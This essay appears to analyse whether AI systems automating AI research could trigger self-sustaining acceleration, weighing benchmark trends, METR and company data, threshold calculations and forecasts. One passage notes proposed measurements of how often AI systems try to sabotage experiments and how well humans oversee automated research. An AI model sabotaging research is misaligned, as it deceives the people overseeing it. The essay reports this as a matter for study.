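Spending on compute also can't grow faster than the economy for long. If it started at 1% of world output and tripled every year while output stayed the same, it would take up all of that output in a little over four years. After that, more compute would have to come from cheaper chips or from an economy made much larger by AI. There is little sign of such economic growth so far. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity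 or employment at their firm in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

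## Do measurements show AI progress speeding itself up?

AI capability is rising fast, and since 2024 it has risen faster than before. AI systems also do a growing share of AI R&D. Both could happen without self-sustaining acceleration, which is progress that speeds up without any growth in human labour or compute. Such acceleration requires each gain in capability to lead to another at least as large. The most direct calculation so far puts the feedback loop at a little over half the required strength, but it relies on some very uncertain numbers.

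### How fast AI is improving

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The pace has stayed roughly the same since, averaging about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

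A steady rise in ECI is exponential growth when measured in compute. The index gains about 15 points each time developers multiply training compute by ten, so a rise of 15 points a year is what they would get by using ten times more compute every year with no better algorithms. The doubling time of this growth has stayed roughly constant since 2024, whereas self-sustaining acceleration would shorten it.

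The speed-up in 2024 also came too early for AI-assisted research to explain much of it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration in three of four measures, all except one based on a test called WeirdML V2. The best fit for those three used two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Developers had also begun to use more compute per answer and more reinforcement learning within the same few months, so it is hard to say which change mattered most.

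At that point, AI was not yet much use as a researcher. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues note that studies at the time had not established that AI made engineers faster. One influential study found that it slowed them down.

### The ceiling on time horizons

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) reports horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon doubled every 89 days from 2024 onward, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period from 2019. Those rates equal 17-fold and 3.6-fold growth a year, so this measure appears to show a large acceleration.

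However, the recent figures depend on very few long tasks. METR had just doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more, but only to 31. It had timed people on just 5 of those and estimated the times for the rest. Even with the new tasks, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was about 12 hours, 2.3 times the central estimate of about 5. METR also found that the trend depended somewhat on the mix of tasks.

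Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its horizon. The newsletter Understanding AI concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real or a statistical artifact. METR could later say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The measure therefore stopped being reliable just as AI systems were taking on much more of the research, when it would have been most useful.

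### How much of the research AI systems do

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Engineers' work has changed a lot, but this doesn't show that research goes eight times as fast, because code is only one part of research and AI systems may write more of it than a person would need.

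Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to cover all of AI R&D. Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from below 1% in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who leads what. Errors in those ratings probably can't explain all of such a steep rise, but the exact share is unreliable.

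OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI said that people still set the research priorities, and that more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

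The technologist Ramez Naam was unimpressed. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, also from September 2026, he read the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. Later figures look different, although they may not cover the same tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update with data to October, estimates how often agents complete research tasks on their own:

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
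|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The averages combine very different success rates for different kinds of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. According to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

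OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount, which suggests a smaller benefit than most other surveys do. If a team of 60 with agents makes as much progress as a team of 100 without them, agents make each person at most 1.67 times as productive, assuming that progress rises no faster than headcount. The same calculation for compute gives at most 1.43. Both figures are well below the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview. However, researchers may have assumed that they could fall back on slightly worse agents, so the benefit of having any agents at all could be larger.

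### Has automation made progress faster?

METR has the best evidence on whether all this activity leads to better models sooner. It worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed staff, and saw internal information about training, compute and unreleased models. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and METR's overall range was 1.3 to 3. Growth in compute didn't explain the change. METR attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in R&D, although it considered that share highly uncertain too.

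Most of the benefit came from researchers using AI as an assistant, and little has yet come from AI working alone. This fits the R&D Automation Index, which puts the share of work that Claude leads at 26%. If Claude did that share instantly and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, so most of METR's estimated speed-up must come from help with work that people still lead.

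METR used Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, which covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. To protect confidential information, Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than usual.

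Shortly before, Anthropic had reported in the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that it found no sustained doubling of its own pace of progress. METR's central estimate is just short of a doubling, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to.

METR's result is harder to reconcile with ECI, where the best score from any company has risen at about the same rate since 2024. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or its own index may be easier to improve on. But if AI-assisted research had nearly doubled the pace of progress at every leading company, the best ECI score should probably be rising faster by now.

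### The 15% threshold

A company could double its pace with AI's help and never double it again. What matters for self-sustaining acceleration is how much each further gain in capability adds to research. In simplified notation, the condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive is

$$r \times u \times s > 1$$

Here $r$ is the return to research, where research effort now includes compute as well as people. The second term, $u$, is the proportional rise in research productivity from one extra ECI point. The third, $s$, is the number of ECI points developers gain when the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency rises by 1.

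They estimate that $r$ is 1 and $s$ is 6.5. Suppose, then, that a better training method makes AI 1% more efficient. ECI rises by 0.065 points. If each point makes research about 15% more productive, researchers become 1% more productive, which is just enough to produce another 1% gain in efficiency. The threshold for $u$ is therefore

$$\frac{1}{6.5} \approx 0.15$$

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. To reach the threshold, Anthropic's research would have to become about 15% more productive when its staff switched from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

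For a rough estimate of the actual value, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. Over that range, they assume, productivity rose fourfold, the figure that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview. This gives

$$u = \frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.09$$

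At 9% per point, the three terms multiply to about 0.56, so each gain would lead to a further gain a little over half as large. Productivity would have had to rise almost 12-fold over those 16 points for the product to reach the threshold of 1. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat in October 2026, some employees said that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. But those were the highest answers, and the models these employees were using probably scored more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would make the required speed-up larger.

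### How reliable are the inputs?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. They assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, so $r = \ln 3 / \ln 3 = 1$. The efficiency figure comes from a 2024 study of pretraining only. The effort figure combines growth in company staff, not all of whom do research, with growth in the world's supply of AI chips. It omits the compute that companies use to run AI researchers, because nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on it. This method may also be misleading here, as it was for Stockfish, because research effort inside AI companies is now changing quickly.

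The 6.5 figure comes from comparing models' ECI scores with the compute used to train them. It implies that doubling the compute adds about 4.5 points. Applying the figure to algorithms relies on the usual assumption that a gain in efficiency raises scores as much as an equal gain in compute, which is doubtful if many improvements work mainly at large scale. The comparison may also attribute to compute some gains that came from better algorithms, if the models with the most compute tend to be the newest.

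The 9% is the weakest number. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold speed-up is very likely too high. The speed-up also applies only to people's work, and research depends on compute as well. If labour counts for half of research effort, making labour four times as productive only doubles the total, and $u$ falls to about 4%. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would put $u$ between 2% and 4% even without adjusting for compute.

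The 9% could instead understate the current value, which is what matters, because it is an average over 16 points. Suppose productivity rose by half over the first 10 points, then from 1.5 times to 4 times the original level over the last 6. The average would be 9%, but the recent value would be 16%, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the value has probably been rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. So a 9% average doesn't rule out that the loop is already strong enough.

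### Changing the rate of algorithmic progress

Published estimates of algorithmic progress vary enough to reverse the conclusion. The table applies Cunningham and colleagues' formula to the estimates they list, with the growth of research effort and the 6.5 unchanged. They did this calculation themselves only for the figure of 3.

| Efficiency gain per year | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Threshold for $u$ | Does 9% reach it? |
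|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | pretraining, small models | 0.37 | 42% | no |
| 2.5 times | pretraining, leading models | 0.83 | 18% | no |
| 3 times | pretraining | 1.00 | 15% | no |
| 3.5 times | all of AI development | 1.14 | 13% | no |
| 10 times | all of AI development | 2.10 | 7% | yes |

The answer depends on whether the estimated rate of progress is above or below about 7 times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the highest estimate. That estimate can't be dismissed as an outlier, because it includes improvements made after pretraining, which have been very important recently.

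However, the table's last row doesn't fit well with the growth of ECI. Training compute has historically grown 4 to 5 times a year. If algorithms also became 10 times as efficient every year, and $s$ were 6.5, ECI would rise by about 25 points a year instead of 15. If algorithms improved threefold, it would rise by 17, which is much closer. Lowering $s$ to about 4 would make tenfold improvement fit a 15-point rise, but it would also raise the threshold to 12%, which 9% no longer reaches. The other way to make the numbers fit is to assume that training compute has almost stopped growing. Companies have published little about their training compute since 2024, but their spending on chips makes such a slowdown hard to believe.

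Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute used for coding agents is an extreme example. If running AI researchers accounted for just 5% of a company's research spending and grew at that rate, total effort would grow about 4.5-fold a year. With efficiency tripling, the threshold would be 21%. But this calculation combines new data on effort with an old estimate of progress, and the extra effort may produce results only later.

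Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second way to estimate $u$ that doesn't rely on people's impressions of their own productivity. An extra ECI point makes each AI researcher more useful, and older data on trading training compute for running compute suggest that this gain is worth as much as 16% to 35% more AI researchers. How much this helps depends on how important AI researchers are to the whole process. If companies spend efficiently, the share of the research budget spent on running them is a good measure of that importance. Even if the gain is 35%, the share would have to be about half for $u$ to reach 15%.

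The share of research spending that goes to coding agents is probably well below that level now, but rising. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, up 62% in a month, and one in ten used at least $23,000 worth. These figures use customer prices, so OpenAI's own costs may be much lower. Its full research budget is also unknown, so these figures aren't enough to calculate the share yet.

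The evidence suggests that the feedback loop between AI and AI research is below the threshold for runaway growth. It was probably far below on average over the past two years, but how far below it is now is unknown. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has nearly doubled is compatible with this, because a loop that can't sustain itself can still speed up research. If each ECI point makes research 9% more productive, a normal year's 15 points make it 3.7 times as productive. Many of those points come from growth in compute and staff, and the acceleration would fade if that growth stopped.

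### Can anyone test the argument before the knee?

The popular argument treats slow progress today as no evidence against a steep rise later. In its most extreme form, where capability goes to infinity, there is a mathematical reason why measurements can't settle the matter. For a growth law $dA/dt = f(A)$, Ord gives the time at which capability becomes infinite as

$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{1}{f(A)}\, dA$$

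There is a singularity if this integral is finite. Suppose researchers have measured $f$ perfectly up to a capability of 1,000. That part of the range adds a finite amount of time, so measuring it can't show whether the whole integral is finite. Growth that followed a square law up to 1,000 might then become exponential and never reach infinity, while growth that had been slowing down might speed up after 1,000 and reach it. Ord concludes that measurements over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the form of the growth law. A feedback exponent above 1 is limited evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 is limited evidence against it.

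The argument can still be tested in practice. We can find out whether AI will make ten years' worth of progress in one without knowing what happens at infinity. A specific growth law also implies near-term predictions. If algorithmic efficiency triples in a year, it doubles in about 7.6 months. Under a square law, the next doubling would take 3.8 months and the one after that 1.9, with a singularity about 15 months after the start of the first doubling. ECI has risen steadily for more than two years, so AI progress as a whole isn't following such a law now.

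The commenter behind the popular argument could reply that the law applies only after human parity. Slow progress would then be weaker evidence against an explosion, but it would still count. For example, someone might initially give an explosion a 50% chance. They might also expect a 50% chance of seeing self-sustaining acceleration by now if an explosion were coming, and a 10% chance of seeing something that looked like it if not. If they see none, they should lower their probability of an explosion to 36%. It should stay at 50% only if they think apparent acceleration is equally likely by now whether or not an explosion is coming. A proponent who insists on that can't also count early signs of acceleration as support.

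Researchers could also test parts of the loop before they affect overall progress. Burtsev would check whether each increase in AI's research ability is becoming more effective at producing the next one, rather than how fast progress is. In Cunningham and colleagues' condition, this means measuring $u$ repeatedly. The case for a takeoff would be much weaker if $u$ stayed at 9% while AI took over most of the research. It would be stronger if $u$ rose to 12% and then 15%, even if ECI were still rising at its usual pace. The test could still miss an acceleration that starts very late because, under Amdahl's law, most of the benefit can come from automating the last few tasks.

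### Measurements that would shift the odds

The most useful experiment would randomly assign research teams models of different ages and compare their progress. Comparing Claude Opus 4.7 with 4.8 wouldn't work well, because the difference between a $u$ of 9% and one of 15% would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between teams. With models five ECI points apart, or about four months of progress, the teams with the newer model should be about 1.5 times as productive if $u$ is 9% and about 2.2 times if it is 15%. That difference should be detectable, although some teams would have to accept worse tools during the experiment, and some research takes longer than that to produce results.

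*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measurements that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. Several concern how well people can oversee AI research, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments, and others relate directly to the feedback loop. The table also includes generation time, which Ord wants leading companies to report separately for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows.

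| Measurement | What would make self-sustaining acceleration more likely | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | It falls faster each year, with no faster growth in staff or compute | Some gains may depend on large training runs |
| Trials of AI, human and mixed teams | AI working alone wins on more kinds of research | People's skills vary, so results are hard to compare over time |
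| Researchers' time, recorded by software | People spend less time on tasks that used to hold up research | Privacy, and people may simply move to other bottlenecks |
| Share of compute used to run AI researchers | It keeps rising without a fall in results per unit of compute | Heavy use doesn't prove that the work is useful |
| Compute as a share of R&D spending | It rises because AI is replacing people's work | It also rises when a company just buys more chips |
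| Generation time | It keeps getting shorter without smaller gains per generation | Different parts of the loop take very different times |

Each of these measurements is easy to misread alone. For example, if a company spent more on running AI systems that do research and its models improved no faster, it might have automated a lot of unproductive work. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using several measurements together. They also warn that benchmark scores can show AI getting closer to automating research but not how far it has left to go, because benchmarks leave out much of what makes research difficult, including vague goals and coordination between projects.

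Companies could start by publishing information they already have. Cunningham and colleagues think the most important unknowns are how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside AI companies, how these companies divide their research spending between people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Publishing the first two would replace several guesses in the threshold calculation. Some of this information is commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report it confidentially to governments, which could publish industry totals.

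Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to publish figures on productivity, the use of coding agents and how often people have to intervene. But according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), neither has proposed a level at which these figures would trigger limits on automation. Chan and colleagues don't propose one either. Cunningham and colleagues' 15% could serve as a provisional level for the feedback loop itself, but given current data it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

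## How far past human research ability could it go, and how soon?

If AI systems take over AI research, progress will probably speed up for a while and then settle at a faster but steady rate, because each cycle of the feedback loop takes some minimum time. Progress will stop altogether at some level. Ord considers this sequence quite plausible. It includes a bend that could fairly be called a knee, but not the endless acceleration that people who make the popular argument expect afterwards.

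The capability AI would reach before progress stopped and the date of the knee point are both very uncertain. Recent forecasts range from 2027 to the middle of the century, partly because forecasters are predicting different events.

### A bend followed by a steady climb

Ord divides the growth of AI capability into four phases. At first people do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI does more of the work, the time needed to develop each generation falls towards what machines alone would need, so the growth rate rises and growth is super-exponential. Once that time stops falling, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than in the first phase. Eventually capability levels off near a ceiling.

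A made-up example shows how large the bend could be. Suppose each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last. The first generation takes a year to develop, and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of three months.

| Year | Generations completed | Growth over the year | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2-fold | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2-fold | 4 |
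| 3 | 2 | 4-fold | 16 |
| 4 | 3 | 8-fold | 128 |
| 5 | 4 | 16-fold | 2,048 |
| 6 | 4 | 16-fold | 32,768 |
| 7 | 4 | 16-fold | 524,288 |

On a logarithmic chart, the line climbs slowly at first, curves upwards over two or three years, and ends up four times as steep as it began. It steepens only because the generations get shorter, since the gain per generation stays the same.

The three-month minimum limits capability after five years to 2,048 times the starting level. Without it, infinitely many generations would fit into those five years. But anyone who had only the figures for years 2 to 5 would see the yearly growth factor double three times in a row, and might reasonably predict a singularity just as the acceleration was ending.

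The steady climb after the bend depends on the assumption that each generation improves on the last by a fixed percentage. If each generation added a fixed amount instead, growth would become linear. If the percentage gain rose with capability, as in the increment rule, growth would keep accelerating even with generations of fixed length, but would never reach infinity.

### What could stop it

Ord lists six limits that could produce the final plateau. Roughly from the lowest to the highest, they are:

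- the starting system, which may have weaknesses that neither it nor its successors can fix
- training data, which may leave out a lot, such as what people know but never put into words
- the type of algorithm, since even the best possible neural network may fall far short of what another design could do with the same compute
- the type of hardware, since even the best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows
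- physical resources, since the solar system has only one star and expansion beyond it would be slow
- intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead

An intelligence explosion could end long before AI reached the limits of intelligence itself, because any of the other limits could stop it first. Two explosions that started from different systems could end at very different levels. Ord adds that AI systems might become so large or complicated that improving them becomes too difficult long before they are close to perfect.

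Data is the only item on this list that gives human ability any special significance. People wrote most of what language models learn from, so a system that learned mainly by imitation might well level off near the best human researchers. Chan and colleagues also report that after 2028 there will probably not be enough new internet data to sustain even today's pace. AI R&D is better placed than most fields to overcome these limits, because agents can quickly test a change and learn from the result, whereas in biology they may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments.

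The case for a much higher plateau is that the human brain doesn't set the other limits. Forethought's argument that people are probably the first animals able to do science, not the best possible ones, applies here too.

A nearby ceiling could be very hard to notice. Ord's simplest model of one is the logistic equation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA\left(1 - \frac{A}{K}\right)$$

$K$ is the ceiling on capability, $A$, and the percentage growth rate falls as $A$ approaches it. When capability is at a tenth of the ceiling, growth is only 10% slower than it would be with no ceiling. Current measures of AI progress couldn't reliably detect that difference, even though capability can double fewer than four more times. Genewein and colleagues also treat the point where growth bends into an S-curve as unknown, and think AI could reach the limits of its current paradigm by the end of this decade.

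In the example above, capability has risen 128-fold by the end of year 4. If the ceiling is 1,000 times the starting level, only about three doublings remain, which would take about nine months at the fastest pace. If the ceiling is a million times the starting level, about thirteen remain, which would take more than three years at that pace. The loop works the same way in both cases until growth starts to slow.

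### A plateau at human level would still change a lot

Even if AI never became a better thinker than the best human researchers, it could still be much faster and more numerous. In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine the most capable person they know thinking sixty times as fast, making instant copies of themselves and sharing whatever any copy learned. A company of such workers might far outperform any human organisation.

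AI work could also keep getting cheaper after the best AI stopped getting smarter. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms together cut the compute cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold each year. If that continued, a task that takes a billion dollars of compute today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and about $1,000 in ten. They call the result cognitive industrialization. The main exception is users who may always need the newest and most expensive models, such as those defending against cyberattacks.

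### How much progress could fit into a year?

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to estimate the size of an explosion driven by software alone. Their model starts when AI can fully automate AI R&D and depends on three main quantities: how much faster research becomes at that moment, the return to research afterwards, and how far software can improve before reaching its limits. The return falls as software nears those limits. They ran the model many times with randomly chosen values for the uncertain inputs.

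They concluded that the explosion would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, but that it was fairly unlikely (about 20%) to compress more than ten years into one. To illustrate three years of progress, 80,000 Hours assumes that each year, better algorithms triple the number of AI workers that the same chips can run. Ten million AI workers would then become 270 million. Ten years of progress would produce about 590 billion, and they would be smarter as well.

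Fitting three years of progress into one year requires an average pace only three times the recent pace. If automation tripled the speed of research on the first day and the return was exactly 1, that would be enough without further acceleration. Fitting ten years into one requires either a much larger initial jump or acceleration that continues for months, as well as enough room for software to improve. If software could improve by only six years' worth of recent progress before reaching its limits, ten years of progress would be impossible, however high the return.

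The estimate of how much room for improvement is left is also the weakest part of the model. It is based on interviewees' guesses about how much more efficient than the human brain AI could become, which other people then reviewed. In an online discussion of the paper, one of its authors called these estimates especially speculative. He accepted that the range should have been much wider, which would make dramatic explosions more probable. This matters because the low probability of ten years of progress in one depends partly on this range. A wider range would presumably also give more weight to explosions that end almost immediately.

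Chan and colleagues calculate that progress could reach ten times today's pace in about a year and a half, but they leave these limits out because they keep the return constant. At that speed, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The calculation indicates how fast the loop could become if the limits were far away, but not how long that speed would last.

### Better at AI research, but not at everything

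The growth models above treat capability as a single quantity, but the loop needs only what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capability, the only kind that feeds back into AI research. Better algorithms could improve broad capability too, but an intelligence explosion could happen in AI research without happening in most of the things people want AI for.

In the growth equation, algorithmic efficiency accelerates if the feedback exponent $p$ is above 1. Whether broad capability also accelerates depends on how much of each gain in efficiency passes through to it. If this passthrough changes by $q$% each time efficiency rises by 1%, the condition for broad capability is

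$$p + q > 1$$

Suppose $p$ is 1.2 and $q$ is −0.3, where $q$ is negative because each improvement in algorithms does less for broad capability than the one before. Their sum is 0.9. Each time efficiency doubles, its growth rate rises by about 15%, while the growth rate of broad capability falls by about 7%. AI companies would see their algorithms improve faster and faster, while their customers would see AI's usefulness grow more and more slowly.

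Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI might solve long-standing mathematical problems and help discover new materials while progress in messier fields stayed slow. Much recent AI progress has relied on answers that a computer can check, and Ord notes that even unlimited compute might not make current AI systems good at tasks with no clear way to score the result. Efficiency could therefore improve without limit and still leave AI worse than people at some kinds of thinking.

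AI research itself includes tasks of both kinds, so the narrow loop could stall too. As in Amdahl's law, if two necessary processes each use half of the compute and AI can improve only one, even perfecting that one would only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They suspect that AI will help most where checking results takes few resources, such as in making finished models run faster, and less with new network designs, which take many resources to test.

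The gap between narrow and broad capability might also close quickly. While trying to improve its benchmark scores, an AI system might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while people use it. That would be useful in almost every field. So a narrow acceleration could last for years without much effect elsewhere, or turn into a broad one after a single discovery.

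### What forecasters expect

Several groups have put dates or probabilities on parts of this process. In August 2025, METR published a pilot study in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) estimated the chance of a large acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues cite its results, along with a May 2026 prediction by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

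The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, updates its predictions every few months. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the group's main milestone, the automated coder, as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) uses a much more demanding milestone, which requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026.

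| Forecaster | Date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's panel | August 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast | By 2029: experts 20%, superforecasters 8% |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | early 2026 | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028 |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI that could build its own successor autonomously | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | June 2026 | AI better than top professionals at all mainly non-physical work | Medians of 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens before 2100 |
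| Chan and colleagues | September 2026 | Automation of AI R&D projects that take months | Mid-2028, from tentative extrapolations |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |

More recently, the AI Futures Project slightly shortened its timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a further update from November 2026, whose title includes the words "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The title refers to *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario of a very fast takeoff.

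### Why the forecasts disagree

The 2028 and 2050 forecasts disagree less than they seem to, because they are for different milestones. A company could stop needing human programmers in 2028, and AI could still be worse than a good lawyer or manager in 2049. An automated coder needs mostly narrow capability, while the Forecasting Research Institute's milestone requires broad capability in every such occupation at once, so the slowest occupation determines the date. But the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

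The agreement around 2028 is also weaker evidence than it looks. Clark and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI are both among Chan's co-authors, so three of the forecasts partly reflect the same people's views. They know more than outsiders about what their systems can do, but their companies benefit if investors expect fast progress. OpenAI's date is a target rather than a prediction, and it gives no probability of meeting it.

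Some of the disagreement is real. Suppose Clark is right that there is a 60% chance of AI that could build its own successor by the end of 2028. If Davidson and Houlden are also right that full automation would have a 60% chance of compressing three years of progress into one, the chance of both is 36%. METR's experts gave only a 20% chance of a tripled pace over roughly the same period, and its superforecasters gave 8%. The events differ somewhat, since effective compute includes growth in hardware, and a company might not let an AI system build its successor as soon as it could. METR's panel also answered before coding agents spread rapidly in 2026. These differences might explain the gap between 36% and 20%, but the superforecasters seem to have much more doubt about the feedback loop itself.

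Forecasts by the same people have also changed a lot. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. Three months later, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The original version of this model relied on METR's time horizon to predict the automated coder, and that measure has since become unreliable for the best systems. It is sensible to revise forecasts in response to evidence, but changes this large show that a median date can hide much uncertainty.

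People also disagree about which feedback loop will matter most, and 80,000 Hours describes two camps. Those who expect a fast takeoff, often from mathematics, philosophy, physics or computer science, focus on algorithms. They expect steady progress followed by an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months. Those who expect a slower takeoff, often economists, focus on chips and robots, and expect acceleration spread over 5 to 20 years. The slower path could still transform the economy. In a growth model from Epoch AI, general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 each would make total output grow by 30% a year, doubling it in under three years.

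This disagreement affects what people should expect at human parity. If the algorithmic loop is strong, the curve of progress might bend fairly sharply soon after AI can do all of the research. If hardware matters more, AI could pass human researchers without an obvious bend, and progress would speed up as new factories opened. Genewein and colleagues suggest that, if AI keeps accelerating, a series of large changes across science and technology might better describe what happens than a single jump when AI reaches human level.

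Experts also seem more confident that the feedback loop exists than that it would be fast. According to 80,000 Hours, they give a 40% to 60% chance that the intelligence explosion argument is broadly correct, but only a 10% chance that AI would become vastly more capable than people within two years of reaching general human-level ability. The article's author thinks 10% is too low. The two estimates are compatible if many of these experts expect the loop to take decades rather than months.
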